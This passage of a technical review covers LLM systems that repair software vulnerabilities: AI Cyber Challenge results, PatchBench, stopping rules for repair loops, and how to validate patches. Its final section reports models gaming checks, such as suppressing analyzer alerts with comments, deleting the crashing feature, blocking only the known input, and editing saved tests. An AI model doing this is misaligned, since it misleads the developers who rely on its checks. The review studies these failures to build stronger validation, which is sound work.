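The competing systems left nine of those 36 unpatched. They had to find the crashes first and share their time among many projects. The winning system allowed 30 minutes per vulnerability, and building one of the projects, Wireshark, a network analysis tool with 4.9 million lines of code, used up most of that time. Two of the leading systems also stopped working partway through the final.

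The competitors and the two simpler agents all failed to repair the same seven Java vulnerabilities. Four of these were infinite loops, which give little information about where the bug is.

### PatchIsland

PatchIsland, the system that Kim and colleagues describe, repaired code for the winning team, Team Atlanta. It receives crashes from a fuzzer that runs continuously, so it has to keep working for days and handle repeated crashes from the same fault.

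#### Why it uses several agents

PatchIsland runs several repair agents because they fix different bugs and fail for different reasons. Its Martian agent depends on a code-navigation server that sometimes failed to start during the final. Another agent, MultiRetrieval, hit a limit on requests to its model. In both cases, other agents completed the patches.

Four workers handle crashes in parallel, and each tries its agents one after another. The system takes the first patch that passes its checks. This rule favors speed, but Kim and colleagues had noticed that some agents quickly produced bad patches, for instance by deleting the function that crashed. Each worker therefore starts with the agents that most often produced correct patches during development. Agents that run at the same time use models from different companies so that they don't all reach the same usage limit.

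Using several agents increased the number of repairs only modestly. Kim and colleagues ran five of the agents separately on 92 vulnerabilities from the competition, five times each, with models including GPT o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The weakest agent patched 72, the two best patched 84 each, and the combined results of all five covered 87. In the full system, the agent with the highest priority made 91% of the successful repairs. The stronger reason to use several agents is that one failure doesn't stop the whole system.

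#### How it removes duplicates

A single fault can produce many crashing inputs. Most fuzzers group crashes by their call stacks, but the same fault can crash a program in different places. Similar stacks can also hide different faults, as in shadowsocks-libev, where the organizers had planted five faults in one function. PatchIsland uses its patches to group the crashes instead:

1. When a crash arrives, the system runs its input on versions of the program that it has already patched. If one of those patches stops the crash, it treats the crash as a duplicate.
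2. When an agent produces a new patch, the system tests it on the crashes still waiting for repair and removes those that it stops.
3. The system also tests the new patch on the crashes behind earlier patches. If it stops those too, the system merges the two patches, so that developers receive one patch for the problem.

Treating crashes stopped by the same patch as duplicates works well if the patches are correct. A bad patch could stop an unrelated crash, and the system would then discard a real finding as a duplicate. Incorrect patches removed three crashing inputs this way during the final, but all three were real duplicates. Kim and colleagues also warn that merging can produce one complicated patch for several separate problems.

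#### Results

After the competition, Kim and colleagues compared PatchIsland with the systems that came second and third, Buttercup by the security company Trail of Bits and RoboDuck by Theori. All three received crashing inputs for the same 92 vulnerabilities. The table also shows how many vulnerabilities each team found in the final and how many of its patches the organizers accepted.

| System | Patched in the later test (of 92) | Accepted patches in the final |
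|---|---|---|
| PatchIsland | 84 (91.3%) | 31 for 43 vulnerabilities |
| Buttercup | 57 (62.0%) | 20 for 34 |
| RoboDuck | 16 (17.4%) | 19 for 28 |

One sentence in the paper swaps the totals for Buttercup and RoboDuck, but the results for individual projects add up to the numbers shown here.

RoboDuck's score of 16 is hard to reconcile with the final, where it had patches accepted for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities it found. Kim and colleagues had to separate the repair part of each system from the rest, which they acknowledge may have disrupted it. About a fifth of RoboDuck's runs ended in a system error, while PatchIsland had none. The two columns also use different standards. In the later test, a patch counted if it stopped the crash and passed the functional tests, with no manual review.

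PatchIsland submitted 42 patches in the final, and the organizers accepted 31. Ten of the 11 rejected patches concerned faults that the organizers had not planted, for which nobody had written suitable functional tests. But one of the accepted patches fixed a previously unknown fault in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. That patch was identical to the fix that PDFBox's maintainers adopted, apart from a blank line.

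### Linux kernel crashes and reviewers' comments

Stopping the crash is often only the first step in repairing a Linux kernel bug. Developers send their patches to public mailing lists, where other developers comment on them, and a patch may go through several versions before a maintainer accepts it. Bai and Zhang collected 6,946 fixed bugs reported by syzbot, Google's service for continuously fuzzing the kernel. They matched the crash report with the discussion and the final patch for as many of these bugs as they could.

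They found 1,099 bugs with more than one version of the patch, and 1,600 steps from one version to the next. Reviewers had made substantive comments before 78.3% of those steps. A keyword search gives a rough idea of the subjects:

| Subject of the comments | Share of steps |
|---|---|
| Whether the patch is correct | 42.1% |
| The message describing the patch | 40.2% |
| Design of the programming interface | 36.7% |
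| Timing faults between parallel operations | 28.9% |
| Incomplete fix | 26.6% |

A crash report contains little of this. For example, it doesn't include which lock a function must hold or the order in which a subsystem's data must be set up.

A bug can also be hard to diagnose even when the final patch is short. The first patch for one warning in the code for HFS+, an Apple file system, changed 76 lines in three files. The accepted fix set two missing values, and it came after five versions, 32 review messages and 1,166 days. In another case, syzbot reported a warning in kcov, the part of the kernel that records which code has run. The accepted fix added one line to the code for short-range wireless communication, which had not stopped kcov's recording when it should have.

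Bai and Zhang used this history to build PatchAdvisor. It first searches the collection for similar crashes, the developers' fixes and the reviewers' objections. A small model that Bai and Zhang trained on past revisions then writes a diagnosis covering the likely cause, the rules the fix must respect and the mistakes to avoid. Finally, Claude writes the patch, and if the kernel doesn't compile, PatchAdvisor sends it the compiler's errors for another attempt.

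The system was tested on six recently fixed bugs. For each bug, the patched kernel was compiled, and the program that had caused the crash was run on it for ten minutes.

| What Claude received | Bugs fixed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Crash report and the developer's first patch | 1 |
| The same, plus similar past cases | 4 |
| Plus a diagnosis by Gemma 3 12B, not specially trained | 4 |
| Plus a diagnosis by Gemma 3 12B, trained on past revisions | 5 |
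| Plus a diagnosis by Llama 3.2 11B, trained on past revisions | 3 |

Past cases made the largest difference. The trained Gemma model helped to fix one more bug, whose cause lay in a different function from the crash. In every other setup, Claude edited the wrong place for that bug. The untrained Llama model had helped to fix four bugs, but training made its advice worse. With only six bugs, these differences could easily be due to chance. The fixes were also already public, and the only safeguard against Claude looking them up was an instruction in the prompt.

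### Results with newer models

The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge ran on models from 2025. On SEC-bench, Codex with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97.3% of the tasks. But the benchmark uses old, public vulnerabilities, and 22% of these patches were nearly identical to the developers' own, so the model may have remembered some of them from its training data.

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, which contains 213 C and C++ tasks from 32 projects. They moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same projects and rewrote the surrounding code so that a memorized patch would no longer fit. They chose only vulnerabilities whose correct fix lies outside the call stack. A patch solves a task only if it stops the original crash and related ones, and the program still behaves correctly on ordinary inputs.

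The table shows seven of the 11 agents tested. Buttercup and RoboDuck ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Atlantis, Team Atlanta's full system, used both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenHands is an open-source coding agent.

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Solves the task |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
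| Atlantis | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 29.6% |

The best general-purpose agents outperformed the three systems designed for the competition, even though those systems also had the newer models. Atlantis also had a budget of up to $20 per task, compared with $5 for the others. The choice of model made a large difference. With the same agent program, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 42.3%.

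All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks, nearly a third of the total. Shen and colleagues left out every vulnerability with a fix inside the call stack, so these results probably understate how well the agents would do on an ordinary mix of crashes.

Systems for finding vulnerabilities have also improved. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) reports 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 open-source projects. Maintainers had confirmed 26 of them and fixed 23, so people still had to deal with each report.

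### Improving the fuzzing program

A similar loop can improve the fuzzing program itself. In *LibLMFuzz*, Hardgrove and Hastings (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash write such programs for four compiled Linux libraries without access to their source code. A script compiled each program, ran it for ten seconds, and returned any error to the model. The model wrote 1,601 versions to cover 558 functions, and 75.5% of the versions compiled and ran without errors. But a fuzzing program can run without errors and still test very little. For a function that prints a JSON object, the model passed eight random bytes as the object's address, so the function never received a real object. Coverage data could reveal this kind of failure, but Hardgrove and Hastings did not measure coverage. FuzzingBrain does use coverage when a model tries to write a crashing input. If the input causes no crash, the system returns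 to the model which functions ran and which branches the program took. *SDLLMFuzz* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also returns the location and call stack of each crash to the model, which uses them to write further inputs. The system favors inputs that reach new code.

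## Deciding how many rounds to run

A loop could keep revising a program as long as its tool reports findings, so a developer has to set a limit. Three or four rounds usually bring most of the benefit. Later rounds still repair a few programs, but they use about as much compute as the early ones and can undo earlier repairs.

### How quickly the gains shrink

In *Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation*, Palavalli and Santolucito (2024) had GPT-4o write configuration files for Amazon's cloud, five for each of 33 task descriptions. After every round, the analyzer cfn-lint checked the 165 files, and the model received the resulting errors and warnings. The total number of errors fell steeply at first, leveled off from about the fifth round and rose slightly in the eighth and ninth. The model sometimes replaced one error with several others, and from the fifth round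 the new errors roughly canceled out the repairs. Six repetitions of the experiment gave similar results.

Loops that use compiler errors and failed tests follow the same pattern. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran five repair systems for up to ten rounds with three inexpensive models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. The table shows the percentage by which each round increased the total number of completed tasks.

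| System | Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat loop | Writing tests | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| CASCADE | Writing tests | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| INTERVENOR | Writing code | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | Writing code | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in the first prompt | Writing code | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
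| LDB | Translating code | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two OpenCodeInterpreter rows show that a large gain in the first round doesn't always mean the feedback loop is good. When the first prompt left out the tests, the model completed few tasks on its initial attempt, and the first round of feedback supplied information that the prompt could have included.

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) allowed seven models up to four repair rounds on short Python problems. The first two rounds produced 76% to 95% of the total improvement. For example, Llama 3.3 70B solved 136 of the 164 problems in HumanEval on its first attempt. It solved 11 more in the first repair round, then two, three and one in the next three rounds.

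Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fitted an exponential curve to this kind of decline:

```
E(t) = E0 × e^(−λt)
```

*E*(*t*) is the effectiveness of debugging at attempt *t*, *E*0 is the initial effectiveness, and *λ* is the rate of decay. Effectiveness has fallen by *θ* percent after

```
t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ
```

attempts, rounded up to a whole number. For Qwen2.5-Coder, *λ* was 0.46, so 80% of the effectiveness was gone after ln(5) / 0.46 ≈ 3.5, or four attempts. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, *λ* was 0.97, and the same loss took two attempts. Most of the 18 models lost 60% to 80% within two or three attempts. The curve fitted three of the models poorly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem within two attempts, which left too little data to fit.

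These models are now old, but newer ones show a similar decline. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on faulty Python programs that the models had failed to fix in one attempt. With a failing test as feedback, the models made most of their successful repairs in the first two of five rounds.

### Why later rounds achieve less

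The success rate declines partly because the loop fixes the easy programs first. Suppose a model receives 100 faulty programs and, in each round, has an 80% chance of fixing each of the 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of fixing each of the 50 hard ones. It fixes about 45 programs in the first round. Only 10 of the remaining 55 are easy, so it fixes about 12 or 13 in the second round and about six in the third. The success rate drops from 45% to 23% to 13%, although the model is no worse at repairing any particular program. A decay curve for a whole benchmark therefore doesn't show that further attempts at a given program are less likely to succeed.

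The type of fault affects how soon the loop fixes it. Arimbur's models eventually repaired about 77% of the programs with undefined-name errors, 66% of those with syntax errors and 45% of those that ran but gave a wrong answer. An error message about an undefined name almost contains the fix, while a wrong answer can have many causes.

Models also repeat failed ideas. After the second round, the models that Jaiswal and colleagues tested kept making similar edits in the same places in the code. Other models move from one fault to another. On one HumanEval problem, Llama 4 Maverick's first program gave a wrong answer, its second used an undefined name, its third and fourth gave wrong answers again, and its last ran until it hit the time limit. Later rounds can still succeed, though. Llama 3.1 8B solved one problem in the third round, after three wrong programs.

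A model with no record of earlier versions can get into a cycle of adding a change, removing it and adding it again. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked two small models to fix bugs in short C++ programs, showing them only the current code and no tool output. The models often got into such cycles, and in some of them the program alternated between correct and incorrect versions.

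The third reason is that rewriting can break working code. Let *α* be the chance that a round repairs an incorrect program and *β* the chance that it breaks a correct one. If a share *p* of the programs is correct, one round changes that share by

```
α(1 − p) − βp
```

The change is positive only while *p* is below *α* / (*α* + *β*). Wang-Lin and colleagues measured an *α* of 10.1% and a *β* of 7.3% when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from incorrect programs and rewrote the whole file each time. If those rates stayed constant, progress would stop once 58% of the programs were correct, since each round would then break as many as it repaired. When the same model started from correct programs, it had an *α* of 4.0% and a *β* of 16.5%, so more rounds would mostly break working programs.

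Good feedback prevents much of this damage by letting the loop stop revising a program once it passes. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) tested the effect with models of one to three billion parameters. When the system kept revising programs that already worked, every round but one broke more programs than it fixed. One pair of models lost a net 6, 7 and 22 problems in three successive rounds. The total number of solved problems rose when the system stopped at the first success. False alarms from an analyzer weaken this protection because they make the loop keep revising programs that already work.

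### Security over five rounds of repair

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) tracked individual security checks through a repair loop. The programs were in Terraform, a language for describing cloud infrastructure such as storage, networks and access rights. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, both much older than current ones. One tool checked whether each version of the code was valid, and the static analyzer Checkov tested it against security rules. The model then received the errors and tried again, for up to five rounds.

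The experiment covered 458 tasks, four ways of prompting and three temperature settings, which control how much the model's answers vary. It produced 5,968 repair histories, each containing the successive versions of one program. Agyekum and Santos tracked 30 Checkov checks across these histories.

#### A stopping rule and its weakness

The table shows the average share of checks passed after each round, with round 0 as the first draft.

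| Round | Programs scanned | Average pass rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,649 | 73.2% | |
| 1 | 3,151 | 74.7% | +1.5 |
| 2 | 2,726 | 81.7% | +7.0 |
| 3 | 1,878 | 83.1% | +1.4 |
| 4 | 1,393 | 83.4% | +0.3 |
| 5 | 1,029 | 82.6% | −0.8 |

Agyekum and Santos treat a gain of less than 0.5 points as too small to justify another round. The fourth round is the first with a gain that small, so they recommend three rounds. A developer can use this result to set a budget in advance, but a loop that applied the rule as it ran would have to complete the fourth round to measure its gain. They also suggest waiting for two small gains in a row, which would have used all five rounds here.

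The choice of threshold matters, because a threshold of two points would have stopped the loop after the first round and missed the seven-point gain in the second. The rule also works only for averages over many programs. If a single program has 30 checks, fixing one raises its pass rate by 3.3 points, so any improvement exceeds the threshold.

A more serious problem is that each row of the table describes a different set of programs. The number of programs rises in the first round because Checkov can't scan invalid code, and the model had by then corrected some of the invalid drafts. It falls later, mainly because programs are dropped once they pass every check, which leaves the more difficult ones in the average.

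This makes the decline in round 5 hard to interpret. The table contains 364 fewer programs in round 5 than in round 4. If all of them had left with a perfect score, the other 1,029 must have averaged about 77.5% in round 4:

```
(1,393 × 83.4 − 364 × 100) / 1,029 ≈ 77.5
```

Those programs would then have improved by about five points in round 5, while the average in the table fell by 0.8. Some programs may have left for other reasons, such as becoming invalid, so five points is only an illustration. But the averages alone can't show that the fifth round was harmful or that the fourth was nearly useless. A fairer calculation would average the same programs in every round, using the final score of each one that had already finished.

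#### Two definitions of regression

A regression occurs when a check passes before a revision and fails after it. Regressions are harder to count in cloud configurations because one check can apply to several resources. For example, if a program creates two storage buckets, the encryption check may pass for one and fail for the other.

Agyekum and Santos therefore used two definitions. The standard definition counts a regression if the check passed for at least one resource before the revision and failed for at least one afterwards. The strict definition requires that it passed for every resource it applied to before and failed for every one afterwards. The following cases show how they differ:

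| Before the revision | After the revision | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buckets pass | Both buckets fail | Regression | Regression |
| Both buckets pass | One passes, one fails | Regression | No regression |
| One passes, one fails | One passes, one fails | Regression | No regression |

In the second case, the program has become less secure, but this does not count as a regression under the strict definition. In the third, the result counts as a regression under the standard definition, although there may have been no change.

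At least one regression occurred in 823 histories (13.8%) by the standard definition and in 194 (3.3%) by the strict one. Agyekum and Santos consider most of the difference an artifact of programs with several resources and defend 3.3% as the cautious estimate. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since the strict definition also excludes cases where only some of the resources lost their protection.

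Both percentages may also understate the risk that a revision causes a regression, because the 5,968 histories include programs that never had two consecutive versions for Checkov to compare. Among the 4,440 revisions with a scan before and after, 24.8% contained a regression by the standard definition and 5.2% by the strict one.

The definition of a regression can change whether one model looks safer than another. When the prompts included retrieved security documentation, 33% to 41% of Mistral's histories contained a standard regression, compared with 2% to 5% of Gemini's. Neither model had any regressions under the strict definition.

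#### Large rewrites and checks that flip back and forth

Revisions that caused a regression by the standard definition changed an average of 140 lines, compared with 54 for other revisions. In 79% of the regressions, the model had restructured the program by adding, removing or replacing whole resources. A script made this classification, and nobody checked it by hand.

Agyekum and Santos suggest locking the parts that already pass and telling the model which checks it has just broken, but they tested neither idea. Asking for smaller edits may not help. When Wang-Lin and colleagues limited their models to one small edit per round, the models damaged correct programs and fell into cycles more often than when they rewrote the whole file. One small edit can leave the rest of the program inconsistent with it.

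The loop later undid 36.6% of the 2,639 standard regressions, usually in the next round. Stopping at the first regression would therefore leave in place some faults that another round would have fixed. Regressions were most common in the third round, at 29.5% of revisions, so stopping after three rounds doesn't avoid the riskiest revisions.

Some repairs were also temporary. In 28.5% of the histories, at least one check flipped back and forth, for example from pass to fail and back to pass. This happened most often with checks on access rights, where the model seemed to alternate between solutions that each satisfied only some of the rules. The 28.5% figure is surprisingly higher than the 13.8% of histories with a regression, since any check that flips back and forth must fail at some point after passing. One possible explanation is that the regression count covers only consecutive versions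 that Checkov could scan, so it would miss a failure if an invalid version came between it and the earlier pass.

These results come from a single run of each configuration, and some histories may combine versions from separate runs. Checkov supplied both the feedback and the scores, so the results measure compliance with its rules, not security in general.

#### How the best result so far hides regressions

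Studies of repair loops often report the best result up to each round. Suppose a program passes 24 of 30 checks at first, 27 after one round and 25 after two. The best results so far are 24, 27 and 27. This series can never fall, so a reader can't tell that the second round broke two checks. In the experiment by Agyekum and Santos, the best-so-far pass rate rises from 73% to 83% but doesn't show the regressions along the way.

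The best result so far is a fair measure if the loop saves and returns its best version. If it returns the last version instead, the user might receive a program that passes 25 checks when the reported one passes 27. A study should therefore report the result for the version the loop returns, along with the number of regressions in each round.

### Revision without tool findings

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, report 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds of revision. They started with ten C and Java programs that tools and experts had judged secure, and asked GPT-4o to improve each one ten times in a row. Static analyzers and human reviewers scored the results, but the prompts contained no tool findings, so the study isn't evidence against loops that feed those findings back.

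They used four kinds of request, each of which produced 100 versions:

| Request | Vulnerabilities | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make the code more efficient | 124 | 37 |
| "Please improve this code" and similar | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

Requests to improve security did the least harm but still introduced new faults, often through mistakes in cryptography. Only 27% of these rounds made the code more secure on balance, and most of those were among the first three. In one example of a vague request, a database function began with safe parameterized queries. The model removed the parameters in the second round and was building queries from strings by the fourth. An analyzer in the loop could have flagged that change.

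The 37.6% figure is hard to interpret because the starting programs had no known vulnerabilities, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Shukla and colleagues don't explain which earlier count they used. The size of the effect is also uncertain because they tested only ten starting programs and one model. Shukla and colleagues recommend no more than three consecutive rounds before a person reviews the code. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-4o: after ten rounds, 43.7% of their series of revisions had more vulnerabilities than at the start.

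### Comparing the remedies

Developers can limit the number of rounds, or they can change what the loop does when progress slows.

| Remedy | What the loop does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Stops after a set number of rounds | Treats easy and hard programs alike |
| Stopping on small gains | Stops when recent rounds have achieved little | Can stop just before a useful round |
| Fresh start | Discards the code and writes a new program | Can discard a program that was nearly correct |
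| Keeping the best version | Returns the version with the highest score | Depends on how reliable the score is |

A fixed budget is the simplest choice and makes costs predictable. Three rounds is a reasonable default, although some loops were still making gains after three. Kiecker and colleagues recommend that researchers justify and report their budgets, because a system allowed ten rounds can look better than one allowed three even if its method is no better. A larger budget also doesn't help with faults that the model can't fix. After ten rounds of Blyth and colleagues' loop, about one program in seven still had a Bandit alert.

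Stopping when further rounds bring little improvement can save money. The debugging system in *TraceCoder* (2026) stops after several attempts in a row fail to improve on the best test score. Hammar and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, instead weigh the expected improvement against the cost of calling the model again. For example, if a round costs 5 cents and a repaired program is worth $2, another round pays for itself only if its chance of success is above 2.5%. They report that their stopping rules are significantly more cost-efficient than earlier ones. A developer using such a rule needs to estimate the chance of success, which could be done from earlier runs on similar programs.

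Coding agents choose when to stop, and they often continue after their tests pass. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) replayed about 6,000 agent runs on real software issues and scored the intermediate versions with hidden tests. Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. In one agent program, mini-SWE-agent, at least 80% of those runs ended with the model submitting the patch it already had when the tests passed.

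Stopping once the same patch had passed its tests twice saved 23% of the cost in a repeat of the experiment. It also lowered the share of solved issues by one percentage point, and the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of more than two points. Yang and colleagues calculate the loss from stopping early as

```
loss = r × u × δ
```

Here *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, and *u* is the share of those in which the agent would have changed its patch later. The last factor, *δ*, is the share of these later changes that would have repaired the patch, minus the share that would have broken it. Stopping early lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score by 2.8 points in the agent program SWE-agent but by only 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent, largely because *u* was 40% in SWE-agent and 10% in mini-SWE-agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early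 improved the results.

Clearing the conversation and starting over gives the model a chance to try a different approach. Adnan and Kuhn tested this on nine models, allowing six attempts per problem with or without a restart. They restarted when the decay curve predicted that debugging had lost 50% or 80% of its effectiveness. Restarting at 50% raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of solved problems from 72.6% to 82.3% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's from 84.1% to 92.1%. All nine models improved with at least one of the two restart points, but two did slightly worse with the 50% one. The benefit may be smaller on new problems, because Adnan and Kuhn chose and tested the restart points on the same benchmark.

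Restarting can also help newer models. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini retry 181 failed repairs of real Python bugs. A fresh attempt with the original prompt succeeded in 29.8% of cases. Adding information about the failed attempt raised this by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The researchers always restored the original code, so they didn't compare a fresh start with further work on the failed version. A loop that restarted after every failure would draw independent samples, and any fair test of feedback needs to compare it with such sampling at equal cost.

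*Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) recommends stopping or restarting if a correct approach to a coding task doesn't appear quickly. The best time to do so probably depends on the program. Restarting makes sense if the model keeps making the same edit or the same checks keep switching between passing and failing, but less sense if the number of alerts has been falling and only one remains.

Keeping the best version adds almost no overhead and protects against late regressions. The loop saves each version with its score and returns the highest-scoring one. It can also go back to that version before the next attempt, as a loop with a gate does. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) similarly proposes restoring the last working version and retrying the failed request when a program changes over a series of requests.

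Whether repair succeeds may depend on the state of the program at the start. Jaiswal and colleagues had models follow wrong instructions for up to five rounds, which damaged the programs further. The models then had five rounds to repair the programs without those instructions, but most of the programs did not recover. The models had already done badly on these programs, so the damage may not be the only reason.

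A loop can combine these remedies by saving its best version from the start, restarting after two rounds without progress, and stopping at a fixed budget. Nobody has tested this exact combination on security findings. The score should also include functional tests, as it does in the loop by Blyth and colleagues.

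## Checking a candidate fix before accepting it

A model can stop a tool from reporting a problem without fixing the program, so a repair loop's results are only as reliable as the check that accepts its patches. Kim and colleagues call a patch plausible if it compiles, stops the reported crash and passes the program's tests, but such a patch can still be wrong. Human patches can be wrong too. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites an earlier finding that about 12% of security patches were defective, with 7% of all patches not fully removing the vulnerability and 5% introducing a new one.

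### Wrong fixes that satisfy the tool

The easiest way to remove an alert is to suppress it. Semgrep ignores a flagged line that carries a `nosemgrep` comment:

```python
return eval(data)                # Semgrep raises an alert
return eval(data)  # nosemgrep
```

Adding a comment that suppresses a warning does not change how the code behaves. Developers sometimes have good reasons to use these comments, and Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show one from a real program that turns off a Pylint warning about a redefined function. CodeCureAgent, the system by Joos and colleagues, also suppresses alerts, but only after classifying them as false. The check on a candidate fix should likewise treat a suppression as a request to dismiss the alert, never as a repair.

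A model can also delete the feature that contains the fault. Meta (2025) uses this C function to illustrate a bug that a fuzzer might find:

```c
void process_input(const char *input) {
    char buffer[8];
    strcpy(buffer, input);
    printf("Processed: %s\n", buffer);
}
```

`strcpy` copies the whole input, so anything longer than seven characters overflows the buffer. This version never crashes, but it no longer does its job:

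```c
void process_input(const char *input) {
    printf("Processed\n");
}
```

Real patches can remove a bug by deleting a whole feature. In the PatchBench experiment by Shen and colleagues, the repair system Buttercup stopped an overflow in nDPI, a library that analyzes network traffic, by deleting all the code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

Another wrong fix blocks only the known crashing input. If that input had 40 characters, a model might add one line before the copy:

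```c
    if (strlen(input) == 40) return;
    strcpy(buffer, input);
```

An input of 39 characters still overflows the buffer. Fixes that are too narrow usually look more sensible than this, and people write them as well. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, describe a fault in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, which the library would write outside the target folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that amounts to this:

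```java
if (!filePath.startsWith(folderPath)) reject();
```

The check stops `../escape.txt`. But if the target folder is `/tmp/x/target`, a file can still end up in `/tmp/x/target_EVIL`, because that path begins with the same characters. The developers fixed this in 2025 by adding a separator to the end of the folder's path before comparing the two.

Returning early at the crash site stops a crash without correcting its cause. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, give an example from the Python interpreter. A user could delete a required attribute of a class and then create an object of that class, which crashed the interpreter in a general-purpose function. The model's patch added a check there:

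```c
    if (seq == NULL) {
        null_error();
        return -1;
    }
```

The real mistake was in the code that creates the object, which treated the required attribute as optional. The developers corrected it there.

A patch at the crash site can also replace a crash with a wrong result. In the mruby fault described earlier, the compiler failed to pack 15 arguments into an array. An agent added a check to the interpreter that the first argument was an array. A similar call to a different method still crashed, and if the first argument was an array, the patched program silently treated it as the complete list of arguments.

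Finally, a revision can remove a validation function that no analyzer rule watches:

```python
def find_user(cursor, name):
    validate_user_input(name)     # the revision deletes this line
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Chen and colleagues report a case of this kind, in which a user asked the model to simplify the code. The program lost a second layer of protection, and neither Semgrep nor CodeQL raised an alert. An SQL injection would still fail because the query has a placeholder. In a more serious case, the model was asked to add a shortcut for administrators and created a path that skipped the permission check. Semgrep again reported nothing.

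### The checks in order of cost

The table lists the usual checks roughly from least to most effort. The exception is the size limit, which takes almost no effort and can run at any point.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compile | Code that does not build | Any fault in code that builds |
| Functional tests | Deleted features and wrong results that a test covers | Untested behavior and most security faults |
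| Rescan | Remaining alerts, new alerts and, with the right setting, suppressed ones | Deleted features and deleted validation |
| Replay of the crashing input | Patches that do not stop the crash | Early returns, deleted features and fixes for that input only |
| Further fuzzing | Fixes for the known input only, and new crashes | Wrong results without a crash |
| Comparison with a reference fix | Deleted features and early returns that change the results | Differences that the test inputs do not reach |
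| Size limit | Sweeping rewrites and large deletions | Small harmful edits |

The time needed to check a fix depends on the project. Bandit can scan a short Python program in a moment, while the LLVM compiler project has about 128,700 tests. *ContraFix* (2026) describes a system that, when a check fails, sends the model the error and the rejected change, then restores the original code before the next attempt.

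#### Functional tests

Tests protect only the behavior they cover. They also need to run the program as its users will, or they can miss faults such as the unreachable servers that Lunghi and colleagues observed. A failing test does not always mean the patch is at fault, since some tests fail unpredictably or depend on the machine. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore also run a failing test on the original program, and blame the patch only if the comparison supports it.

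#### Rescan

A rescan must ignore suppression comments, as Semgrep does when run with `--disable-nosem`. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) found that ai-deep-sast, Cisco's wrapper for Semgrep, runs Semgrep without this option. The wrapper's reports contain neither the suppressed alerts nor a count of them.

The rescan should also cover the whole project, because a model may have moved the flagged code to another file. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) lists relocation among the reasons findings disappear, along with direct fixes, restructuring and deletion. Even a complete rescan can't show that the code is secure, because programs with no analyzer findings are often insecure.

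#### Replay

Iranmanesh and colleagues distinguish three outcomes of a replay: the attack works, the program blocks it, or the run is inconclusive, for example because the build failed or the time ran out. They do not count an inconclusive run in the patch's favor.

The repair model must also be unable to change the checks. In P2Patch, a script restores the saved attacks if the model edits or deletes them.

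*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a two-sided replay. The attack must work on the original program, fail after the patch, and work again once a script has removed the patch. This helps rule out an unreliable crash that happened not to occur on the patched run. All 23 patches in a small trial passed, but the results came from the agent's own record of its runs, and no one repeated them. Passing doesn't show that a patch is correct, since a patch that deleted the attacked feature would also pass.

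#### Further fuzzing

A fuzzer can look for other inputs that trigger the same fault. Shen and colleagues ran two fuzzers on each vulnerable program, for ten minutes each. One started from the known crashing input, followed the same path through the program and then branched off. It found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, while the other, an ordinary fuzzer, found a median of four. A check with little time for fuzzing should therefore start near the known crash.

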